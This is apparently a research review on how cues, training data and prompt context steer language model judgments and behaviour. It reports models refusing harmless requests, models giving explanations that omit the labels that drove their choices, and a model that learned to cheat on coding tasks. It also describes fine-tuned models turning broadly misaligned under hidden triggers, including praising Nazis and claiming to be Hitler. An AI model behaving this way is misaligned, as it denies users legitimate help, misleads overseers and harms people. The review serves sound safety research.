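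All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users, and no model's preferences were circular. When models had the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, 11 of the 13 still produced the same order. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

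Asking a model directly which source is more credible is a less dependable test. Across 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the direct question usually gave a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 it reversed a significant preference the model had shown when resolving conflicts.

Schuster and colleagues think that training text reflects people's ideas about credibility and that models learn these ideas implicitly. They did not test this, and one result fits it poorly. The studies they cite find that people give men more credibility, yet most of the models slightly favoured women. Post-training may have changed that preference, but this is a guess.

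The ranking is stable across models but easy to overturn. The researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical copies of a conflicting table from one social media user. The second copy adds no evidence, but it moved the models' preferences by an average of 30 points, and all of them now favoured the repeated claim. Attributing the two copies to different users moved preferences by about 34 points. When the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, preferences moved by only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. So the number of copies mattered far more than the number of people making the claim, though it should matter less. Similarly, a statement seems more accurate to people after a single repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

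Telling models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way its original version answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when the model chose between a government source and an unattributed table, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the correction carried over to a new kind of source.

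### Knowing the track record without using it

A source's name is at best indirect evidence of how often the source is right. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) instead gives the model each source's track record. The sources in its 500 scenarios are neutral observers without famous names. In the central test, two observers give conflicting reports. One has been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swap only the two records and count how often the model's choice follows the better one.

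A careful judge would apply Bayes' rule, treating each observer's record as the chance that the observer is right and assuming that exactly one of the two is right and that nothing else favours either. The chance that the better observer is right and the other wrong is proportional to 7/8 × 4/8, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 1/8 × 4/8. The odds are 7 to 1, so the better observer's report has an 87.5% chance of being correct. A judge that always picks the likelier answer would change its choice after every swap, an effect of 100 percentage points.

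Of the 13 models tested, these six show how widely the results varied in the most tightly controlled scenarios. Figures after the first column are changes in percentage points, and a minus sign shows only the direction of the change.

| Model | Correctly names the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
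| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

Every model in the table could identify the better record when asked, but for two of them this knowledge had almost no effect on their choices. Qwen3.5-27B responded far more to the order of the reports. The quality of the current evidence, such as whether a photograph showed all or only part of the item's label, never shifted a model's choices by more than about 15 points.

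Two reports are independent if they rest on separate observations. The effect of independence depended heavily on how Zhang and colleagues set up the scenario. In another test, they kept two messengers and changed only whether both relayed the same observation or each relayed a separate one. This moved GPT-6 Sol by 42.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 58.7, while repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B by only 2. That is close to the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' prompts spelled out where each report came from. Models may handle repetition better when the text makes its origin explicit.

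Changing the prompt also partly reversed the neglect of track records. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to records under any of these conditions. A model can therefore have the relevant information and still respond weakly to a cue because of how it uses that information in a particular prompt.

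### Signals inside the model

If models learn cues to trustworthiness from text, their internal activity should contain some trace of those cues. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) looked for such a trace in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,400 first-person accounts of buying or using something, along with readers' ratings of how trustworthy the accounts were. For each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier words, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether readers had rated the account high or low.

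The activity of the best attention heads predicted trust with 66.5% accuracy in Llama, 66.9% in Mistral and 61.8% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on the trust ratings strengthened this signal but left it in the same parts of the network. The same activity also predicted whether the writers had described events as fair or certain, two qualities that psychologists connect with trust.

These accuracies are modest, and picking the best head inflates them. Models of this size have roughly 800 to 1,000 heads, and the test set contained 280 accounts, a fifth of the total. With evenly split ratings and independent heads, the best of a thousand classifiers guessing at random would score around 60% on that test. Yeo and colleagues could also read the signal from later points in the network, so luck is less likely to explain all of it. But they did not change the activity to see whether the model's judgements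 changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the signals arise in pretraining, although all three models had also been through post-training. The ratings record how trustworthy an account seemed to readers, so a convincing lie would be rated highly.

### Graders that leave out the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations of their choices reveal which cues they use. Six models each compared two answers to a factual question, or two short stories, then chose the better one and gave a reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as one saying that an expert had written the text or that it dated from 1950. They swapped the labels, measured how much the choices shifted, and counted how often the explanations mentioned the label.

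Labelling a text as written in 2025 instead of 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71. Neither model mentioned the date in any explanation. Qwen3-235B's choices between stories shifted by 74 points towards authors labelled as educated, and 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Graders also favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown sources. Some of these effects were small. Each dataset had 100 pairs, so GPT-4o's 6-point preference for "human" over "language model" on factual questions amounts to six verdicts.

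Explanations can also mention factors that barely affect a model's choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any model, and no explanation mentioned them. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed the strongest influences and overestimated the effect of ethnicity.

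*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to labels in newer models. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it was traditional. Participants read that the comments came from a person, an AI, or one of these with help from the other, or saw no label. They gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when these were labelled as written by a person, compared with 2.53 for the AI label and 2.40 for no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

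The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Marioriyad and colleagues put two texts with opposing labels in the same prompt, which draws attention to the contrast, while Nahar and colleagues had models rate each comment alone. A fallacy is also a definite error that a grader can find, whereas two decent stories may be so close in quality that a label decides the choice. The second study's labels identified authors as human or AI, and in the first study such labels had weaker effects than those giving dates or education. Evidence on authorship labels is also mixed. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and model graders trusted identical content more when its label named a human author.

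### Twenty million questions about places

Questions about appeal are harder to assess because they often have no correct answer. The largest audit of this kind is *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), by Kerche, Zook and Graham. Between March and May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, 20.3 million questions. Each question named two places, for example "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and they instructed the model to pick one. The audit covered 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few of them, and 311 qualities ranging from business climate to "better vibes".

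The researchers asked the model about each pair of places in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose the other place both times. A country could therefore score from −196 to 196 on each quality. France came first for artistic people and bread, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked near the bottom. High-income countries were in the top group for smart people, and Chad came last. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to place the most beautiful people in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents.

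Kerche and colleagues trace the rankings to the training text and to the people and companies that build the models. They describe five overlapping biases:

- Availability bias favours places with a lot of accessible text, especially in English.
- Pattern bias repeats frequent pairings of words. If "beautiful skyline" appears ten times as often with one city as with another, the first city will rank higher for beauty.
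- Averaging bias reduces many accounts of a place to one dominant impression.
- Trope bias recycles stereotypes, such as North Korea as the stingiest country.
- Proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something countable, such as venture capital for entrepreneurial spirit.

They argue that better data would not remove the problem, because the text comes from a world where some places have long had more power to describe themselves and others. When the University of Oxford (2026) announced the study, Graham said AI amplifies the biases in the data it learns from.

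The audit establishes the rankings much more firmly than their cause. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion of causes is interpretive and that they did not correlate the rankings with other measures. They also had no access to the training text. Their five biases could explain almost any outcome. Scarce text is supposed to explain why many African countries rank low for art, but also to help explain why Iran ranks first in poetry, where a few famous poets supposedly dominate the little text available. The amount of text cannot be the full explanation. Questions about the ugliest or smelliest neighbourhoods fitted the same pattern as those about beauty, whereas a model that simply favoured much-discussed places would choose them for both good and bad qualities.

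*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all put the United States first most often when recommending travel destinations. DeepSeek's developer is Chinese, so shared training text seems a better explanation for this result than the nationality of the designers. The evidence is weak, though, and DeepSeek tended to recommend European cities for weekend trips.

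In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), a ChatGPT spokesperson objected that forced choices and older models don't reflect typical use or current behaviour. Kerche and colleagues themselves say that forcing a choice suppresses nuance, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether a smaller set of these rankings holds when the task changes. But even forced choices between two countries could have been random, and repeating a question gave the same answer 97% of the time.

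### A taste for machine-written prose

Experimenters can isolate the effect of style more easily than that of fame, because they can rewrite a description without changing the object. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models were then shown one human and one machine description and chose which item to buy or recommend. For products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human text, so both versions drew on the same facts.

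When GPT-4 wrote the machine version of a product description, models chose that product 89% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The gap was smaller for papers (78% for models and 61% for people) and films (70% and 58%). When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, there was almost no gap, with models at 56% and people at 57%. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, with six judging each kind of item.

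Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a model rates something more highly when machine-like prose describes it. Yu (2025) replied in a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might favour certain regularities of style, or that the machine texts might be better written. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. People's choices are also evidence against better writing as the full explanation, at least for products, where they usually preferred the human-written version.

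Models do not seem to favour their own writing specifically. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same choices to see whether each model favoured its own text more than that text's general appeal would predict. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. Each of the five models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the counts are public.

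Familiarity could explain why language models share a taste. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which model graders gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text a model finds easy to predict word by word, regardless of who wrote it. Models trained on similar text would tend to find the same prose predictable. But the reanalysis used only tallies of choices, so it cannot show that predictability caused them.

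The grading experiments make it unlikely that models favour machines as such. The graders tested by Marioriyad and colleagues preferred text *labelled* as human, while the models in this study preferred text *written* by a machine. Both findings can be true if labels and style are separate cues, each with its own associations in the training text.

### When is a cue sound?

Relying on reputation is often reasonable. Suppose a government agency is right 95% of the time and an anonymous user 60% of the time, and they disagree on a question with two possible answers. The odds that the agency is right are 0.95 × 0.40 to 0.05 × 0.60, a probability of about 93%. A model that always sides with the agency will be wrong in about 7% of these disagreements. Those mistakes do not show that the model has learned a proxy, because a perfect reasoner with the same information would make them too.

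A cue is sound if it still predicts what matters after the judge has accounted for all the other available information. A test can distinguish sound use of reputation from use of it as a proxy only if the reputable source is wrong and the model has evidence of this. If an inspection record that is right 99% of the time supports the user over the agency, the user's answer is about 89% likely to be correct, and a good judge should switch to it. Seven more users who agreed after checking independently would also be just enough to outweigh the agency, but a second copy of the first user's post adds no evidence and should not affect the judgment.

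Models fail the last of these tests in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, where a copied table outweighed a government source. They do better with decisive evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, most of their models chose correctly at least 96% of the time. The graders had both texts in full, so labels should have added little, yet dates and education still changed many verdicts. A recent date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer if knowledge has advanced since 1950, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better.

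Reputation can also mislead when the subject changes. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Ranking newspapers above individuals would give the wrong result here, as would ignoring Oppenheimer's expertise.

The most direct test would combine the two source experiments. Schuster and colleagues varied the kind of name without giving a track record, and Zhang and colleagues varied the record without using prestigious names. A researcher could give a national newspaper a record of 4 out of 8 and an unknown user a record of 7 out of 8, then see which one a model believes. If a model uses the name only as evidence of reliability, it should largely rely on the explicit record instead and believe the user. GPT-6 Sol might well do this, because its choices closely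 followed the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record almost every time but never acted on it, so its choice would probably depend on the name or on something else in the prompt.

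## Why does a model behave differently when a prompt resembles its training data?

Post-training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, write code, correct mistaken users and comfort distressed ones. Developers usually assemble the examples for each behaviour separately. A dataset about refusing, for instance, contains many refusals but may contain few harmless requests that look dangerous. Such examples show the model when to use a behaviour but seldom when not to. The model has to match each new prompt to a behaviour, which *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls routing. Any feature that separated one dataset from another in training, such as formal wording or mathematical notation, can affect the routing.

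When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The reply contains the right sum, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the error. They then tried dozens of rewordings of "Is 2+5=7?", 20 times each. Haiku never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" but always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?". Writing the 5 as 5.0 cut the rate of "no" answers to 5%, while writing the 2 as 2.0 left it at 100%. It also always answered "no" to "Is 2+5≠7?", which is the right answer. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording and did not trace this failure to particular training examples.

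### A search for misplaced behaviour

SURF, a search program built to find more failures of this kind, needs access only to a model's replies. A researcher first describes a failure, such as wrongly correcting the user. The program selects up to five features from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test replies, and a judge model scores the reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.

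SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. If two kept prompts mention invoices and score 90 and 80, "mentions invoices" gets a weight of 170, and more prompts in the next round will mention invoices. A round typically has 360 prompts, and a search runs for up to about 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on different features.

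In the searches, GPT-5.1 wrote Python code in response to a list of suggestions such as going for a walk if it's sunny, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. The table gives the percentage of the 75 outputs from each search that showed the failure.

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
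|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly correcting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages come from a targeted search and give almost no indication of how often the failures occur in ordinary use. A value of 100 means that the program tried thousands of prompts and found 75 harmless ones that the model refused. Comparisons between models are also rough because each search ended with its own set of prompts.

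The failures were repeatable, though. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from several searches 20 times each and collected 100 replies to every version. Except in the maths searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation with Claude, reduced the failures much more. People who use Claude through Anthropic's app therefore probably see fewer failures than developers who send prompts without a system prompt.

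### From the failure back to the data

Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. Their second program, TURF, starts from a bad reply. One language model describes ten features of the reply without being told what counts as a failure, and a second picks the three features most responsible for the failure. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training replies and counts the features their prompts share. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count.

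Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate words. TURF found very formal vocabulary in the prompts of 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Another trigger was LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of the answers used a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it makes up the program's output. Adding LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning made the model use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

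Counting matching examples doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that reject the premise. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced such false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as intended.

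A second test concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ended answers to two-part mathematics problems in over 100,000 training examples. Models trained without the phrase never produced it.

The retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's developers also released versions saved after each later stage, and in these the habits sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened but generally persisted. Murray and colleagues found the habits in the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

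### Emergent misalignment

A prompt that resembles training data can bring out harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow set of bad examples to broadly bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. The effect depended on context from the start. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

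Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads beyond the fine-tuning data through ordinary generalisation, which researchers can predict before the harmful training begins. A popular alternative explanation is that the training brings out a malicious persona. The researchers ran 822 test prompts through the original models and measured how close the internal activity for each prompt was to the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure comes from the best-performing layer of each network, so it overstates the typical correlation, but the relationship held across many layers. Distance may not be the only cause, because in three of the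 four datasets the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly.

### Mixing in good examples

Developers would rarely fine-tune a model on bad examples alone, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed them with good ones. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions about making money quickly or being bored on a road trip. When the first question mentioned the maritime industry and the second a fishing trip, 4.3% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, respectively. Neither question asks for a recipe, so the cues triggered misaligned behavior beyond writing poisonous fish recipes.

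Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then tested them with and without a system prompt telling them to format answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased these rates only to 25.0% and 43.3%, so 20% was enough to produce most of the effect. Without the Python prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the misaligned training data.

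A model may fit bad training examples either by behaving worse everywhere or by behaving worse only in contexts that resemble those examples. Good examples from other contexts discourage only the first solution, because a model that behaves worse everywhere would fit them poorly.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Under the Python prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten in 2,400. That was ten times the rate without the prompt, but ten answers are too few to support a strong conclusion. Stronger evidence comes from MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic, whose results Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The Anthropic team trained a model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became broadly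 misaligned. Later safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent.

### Why clean data can strengthen a trigger

Adding good examples can even create a trigger that the bad examples alone did not. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows this with bird names. In 600 training examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an outdated name from an 1838 book. After training on these, Qwen3-8B answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other names.

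Their explanation is a simple regression, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a model predicts old-fashioned style from two features, the task of naming a bird and the name Michael, and the task is three times as prominent in the input:

style = 3t + g

Here t is the weight on the task and g is the weight on the name. In the 600 examples, both features are present and the style should be 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and training that tends toward small weights gives t = 0.3 and g = 0.1. A general question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so its predicted style is only 0.1. The added examples contain the task without the name, and their style should be 0. Fitting both sets of examples requires t = 0 and g = 1, so the name alone now produces the full effect.

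If this is right, good examples that contain a trigger should weaken it. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested that prediction in *ContextLift* by fine-tuning a model on bad security, legal or medical advice mixed with general safety examples. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But adding one sentence about the user's situation in the same field as the bad advice, without asking for advice, raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

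Mai and Kaczér then replaced half of the safety examples with copies of the other half. They added sentences from the bad-advice prompts to these copies and left the good answers unchanged. The rates with the cue fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Copies without an added sentence did not help, while adding sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement. Much of the cue may therefore have been a user describing a situation before asking a question, whatever the subject. When users asked for advice in the trained field, the models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time.

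Training on reasonable answers can also make a model give misaligned ones. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on reasonable answers about choosing farm animals by sex. When they asked the models about fairness between men and women, the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. A filter that checks training examples one at a time would pass this data. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one, but adding good examples about privacy did.

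### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is another way to contain the effects of bad training examples. Developers add an instruction to the examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when people use the model. If the model attributes the behaviour to the instruction, training should change its behaviour less when the instruction is absent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

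The training instruction can itself trigger misaligned answers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" instruction. On average, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. Part of that increase may be obedience, since the instruction asks for malice, but obedience less easily explains misaligned answers to harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers in an inoculated GPT-4.1, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

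They also tested a dataset in which 90 answers with a distinctive format matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to make the claim at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between training runs. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it triggered the claim.

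Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts act as triggers. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on the inoculated training examples. For misaligned answers, a prompt's strength as a trigger had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the similarity of this activity and 0.67 with the similarity of the text. They chose the layer that gave the best correlation. They also did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed, so similar activity may accompany the triggering without causing it.

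Dubiński and colleagues examined two features of reinforcement learning that might make inoculation safer. The first is on-policy data, meaning answers the model wrote itself. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The training instruction later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the effect of harmless and opposite prompts. Switching to on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

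The second feature is the written reasoning that models often produce before an answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers under the training instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers generated the examples with reasoning and then deleted it. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the empty markers left behind or differences in the answers.

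Newer versions of inoculation have the same weakness to some degree. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses instructions that contain an invented word. The trained model's misalignment rate was 0.21 under an ordinary prompt and 0.51 under one that mentioned "quarantine mode" but not the invented word. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the instruction on only some of the training examples and gives the others varied neutral prompts. On average over six experiments, this made the unwanted trait appear less often under other prompts. That fits the regression account, because the neutral examples show the model system prompts that do not go with the trait.

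### Training as selection among policies

So far, training has taught models a link between a cue and a behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a model that already contains several such links, so that reinforcement learning only has to choose between them. They write the model as a mixture:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

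Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. Each πᵢ is a conditional policy, which can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Each weight wᵢ is the probability that πᵢ produces the answer, and the weights add up to 1.

Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts. The whole mixture earns r̄ = w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. Barzdukas and colleagues hold the policies fixed, set each weight to wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / (e^(η₁) + … + e^(η_N)), and let training adjust the numbers η to increase r̄. The slope of r̄ with respect to ηᵢ is

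wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Training therefore raises η for policies that receive more reward than the current average and lowers it for those that receive less. As the policies with lower reward lose weight, the average rises, until only the policies with the highest training reward keep any weight. The formula does not include rewards on other kinds of prompt, so a policy can keep its weight even if it behaves terribly on all of them.

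The formula also applies to policies that tie for the highest reward. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the slopes are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The first policy's lead over the second grows, although both earn the same reward. In this model, then, when a proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward, training tends to favour whichever was more common before reinforcement learning began.

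Barzdukas and colleagues put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice questions and wrote example answers for two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer starts with the policy's name to show which one is active. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on equal numbers of examples from both policies, and it then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

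They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Gemma switched almost entirely to Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Gemma had not lost the ability to answer them, since it scored about 0.65 on the same test before this training. Training on label B had the opposite effect, shifting Gemma to Bob.

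Alice's share doubled, but accuracy did not change in proportion. The researchers attribute this to their test, which always took the model's most probable next word and so exaggerated small imbalances between Alice and Bob. When they instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern also appeared in three other models, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. A version with 20 policies and six labels gave a similar result. After training on three of the labels, accuracy was about 60% on those three and zero on the others.

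Another version used years as labels. One policy answered questions from years up to 2024, another up to 2025 and the third up to 2026, and each refused questions from later years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model to the later policies, but its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. If training only reweighted the three policies, accuracy had to stay at zero, because none of them answered questions from 2027. A model that could learn a new policy might have done better.

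### Ordinary models

In these experiments the researchers chose both the cue and the behaviour attached to it, so the results show that training can produce such failures, but not how common they are. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as deliberately simple and do not expect it to resemble natural failures closely. Their formula treats the policies as fixed, although reinforcement learning can change them, and nobody has shown that a commercial model consists of a few fixed policies.

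There is better evidence that ordinary data can create triggers. Nobody designed Tülu 3's mixture to make models respond to formal words with code, and Bakman and colleagues also found their effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset of instructions and answers. Murray and colleagues established that the commercial models fail, but not why.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins arose in a deployed product, and OpenAI could examine the training behind it. Based on figures OpenAI published, the word "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per reply with the Nerdy personality as without it. The Nerdy prompt made the habit more common, but the habit also grew without it. In terms of the mixture model, "use creature words when the prompt is nerdy" and "use creature words everywhere" earn the same reward if developers apply that reward only to nerdy prompts.

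Developers who know the cue can include it in their tests, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fish and Python. If they don't know the cue, finding no problems on standard questions is weak evidence of safety. SURF can search for unknown cues, but someone must first describe the failure to look for, and Murray and colleagues applied it only to single replies. A cue may also build up over a long conversation, or come from the kind of task a user sets, such as writing a news article instead of a video script.

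## Does a language model keep the same preferences across deployment contexts?

The kind of task a user sets can change a model's choices even if nobody trained the model to misbehave in that task. For example, a model deciding which of two countries to praise may choose one in a news article and the other in a video script. If it does, measuring its preference in one task may be little help in predicting its choice in the other.

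One view is that a capable model brings a single set of values to every task. The best argument for this is that a model's choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes fit on one scale, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. There would be little reason to expect either if a model only repeated scraps of its training text.

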